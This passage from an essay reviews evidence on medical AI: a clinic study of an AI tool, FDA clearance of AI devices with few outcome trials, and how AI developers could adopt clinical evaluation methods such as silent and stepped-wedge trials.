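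The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who didn't. Outside doctors reviewed the records of more than 5,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In absolute terms, about one visit in 18 avoided a diagnostic error and one in 14 avoided a treatment error.

Patients' own reports were less conclusive. When staff followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers also worked from written notes, so part of the apparent improvement might reflect better notes rather than better care. OpenAI staff co-wrote the study, the kind of arrangement Park and colleagues advise against.

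The tool ran silently for clinicians without access, so the researchers could see how often it would have raised a red alert. At first, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. After managers coached staff and followed up on their use of the tool, the rate fell to about 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other. As with a new operation, having a capable model wasn't enough until people had learned to work with it.

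### How few products complete the sequence

Most AI products in medicine reach the market without a trial like MASAI. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues reviewed the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 to registered prospective trials. Twelve had results on ClinicalTrials.gov, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

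Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the linked trials. Of the 34 trials, 32 were sponsored by companies, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit, and 25 had no more than 500 participants.

The legal route to market largely explains this. Most of these devices went through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and usually doesn't need a new clinical trial. The older product may itself have had little testing, so successive devices can reach the market on weak evidence. Companies that copy approved drugs also skip the large trials, but the original drugs have been through them.

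Abulibdeh and colleagues add that investors reward clearance more than proof of benefit, and insurers may pay for a cleared device without that proof. Running a trial at several hospitals means working with different record systems and training staff at each site. By the time the trial ends, the company may have replaced the version being tested. The FDA can approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, but the plan doesn't supply patient evidence that the first version lacked.

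More than 34 devices have probably been tested, because the search relied mainly on trial links in FDA summaries and couldn't count companies' unpublished studies. The review lists no trial held in a single country outside the United States, so it apparently missed MASAI, which tested Transpara, a device the FDA has cleared. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not compare these devices with devices that lack AI, which may have similar gaps. Some AI devices do simple jobs, such as measuring an organ on a scan, and a trial of death rates would make little sense for them.

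*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of randomised trials for six of 691 AI devices cleared by 2023. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found no reported clinical testing for nearly 23% of the orthopaedic devices it studied.

Researchers are running many trials of medical AI, but a lot of them are at an early stage. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, identified 8,532 registered studies up to April 2026. About 31% were randomised. In 38% of the studies the AI system was being validated on existing data, and in 21% it was in silent evaluation. Half of the studies had fewer than about 200 participants. Language models did most of the classification, so the percentages are approximate.

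Universities and other non-profit bodies sponsored 83% of these studies, while companies sponsored nearly all the trials linked to cleared devices. This suggests that much of the research concerns tools that aren't on sale, and that most products on sale have few public trials.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose tests on varied existing data before clearance, live studies of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and later trials of at least 2,000 people that measure patients' outcomes. A trial of 2,000 is large enough only for common outcomes. If 10% of patients normally return to hospital, a trial with 1,000 people in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 6.5%. MASAI included more than 100,000 women, and its results still didn't show whether AI had reduced interval cancers.

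### What a general-purpose model could adopt

Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, argue in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that evaluation methods designed for one task don't suit models that perform hundreds or thousands. They propose evaluating a model's most important uses in health care, such as checking symptoms or summarising a patient's notes, and setting pass marks for each product according to its risks. For products close to release, they suggest silent trials, pilots or staged rollouts.

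A developer could adopt the surgical record without defining every use of its model. Internal deployment is a natural place to start, because it has few users and the product is still changing. The developer would log the date and reason for each new version of the model, its instructions and its monitors. It would also report how often failures occurred before and after each change, including for models it abandoned. OpenAI's account of its long-running model included parts of such a record, but not the number of users or incidents.

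The DECIDE-AI items on users would also apply to previews of AI models. A preview report could include how much experience the participants had with AI agents, what training they received and how often they overrode the model. If failures fell during the preview, readers could judge whether the model had improved or the participants had learned to avoid its weak points.

Silent trials work well for a chatbot, because a new version can answer copies of real requests without anyone seeing the answers. OpenAI's tests on past ChatGPT conversations are similar. Silent trials work less well for an agent that takes actions. If the current version opens a file that the new one would have deleted, their situations differ from the next step on, and the developer can't tell from the old version's records what the new one would have done. The developer could let the new version continue in a simulated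 copy of the customer's system, as long as it couldn't reach the real one.

Park and colleagues also list the stepped-wedge trial, in which every site eventually gets the tool, but at different times. An AI developer could divide 40 business customers into four groups and switch one randomly chosen group to a new agent each month. The customers still waiting would serve as a comparison group for the same period. This design suits a company that wants all its customers to have the product soon, but slow harms could go unnoticed because the last group waits only a few months.

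Other parts of the sequence need conditions like those in a clinic. MASAI studied one task, with an established method for comparison and health records that could link a screened woman to a later cancer diagnosis. A company that runs a general chatbot usually sees only the conversation, so it may never find out if someone follows bad advice about chest pain and goes to hospital.

The Penda study in Kenya shows how a general-purpose model can still be tested this way. GPT-4o had no defined medical task until Penda gave it one, added it to the clinics' record system, and assigned clinicians to act on its advice. A law firm or a software company could do the same for one job, with outside reviewers who check the work without knowing who used AI. The results would apply only to that job and that way of using the model, so the Penda study is little evidence that GPT-4o gives safe advice to patients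 who use it without a clinician.

Customers can't run such trials without the developer's help. MASAI took 20 months to enrol its participants and then followed them for about two years. A customer planning a study on that scale would need the developer to promise to keep the same version of the model available until the last participant had used it.
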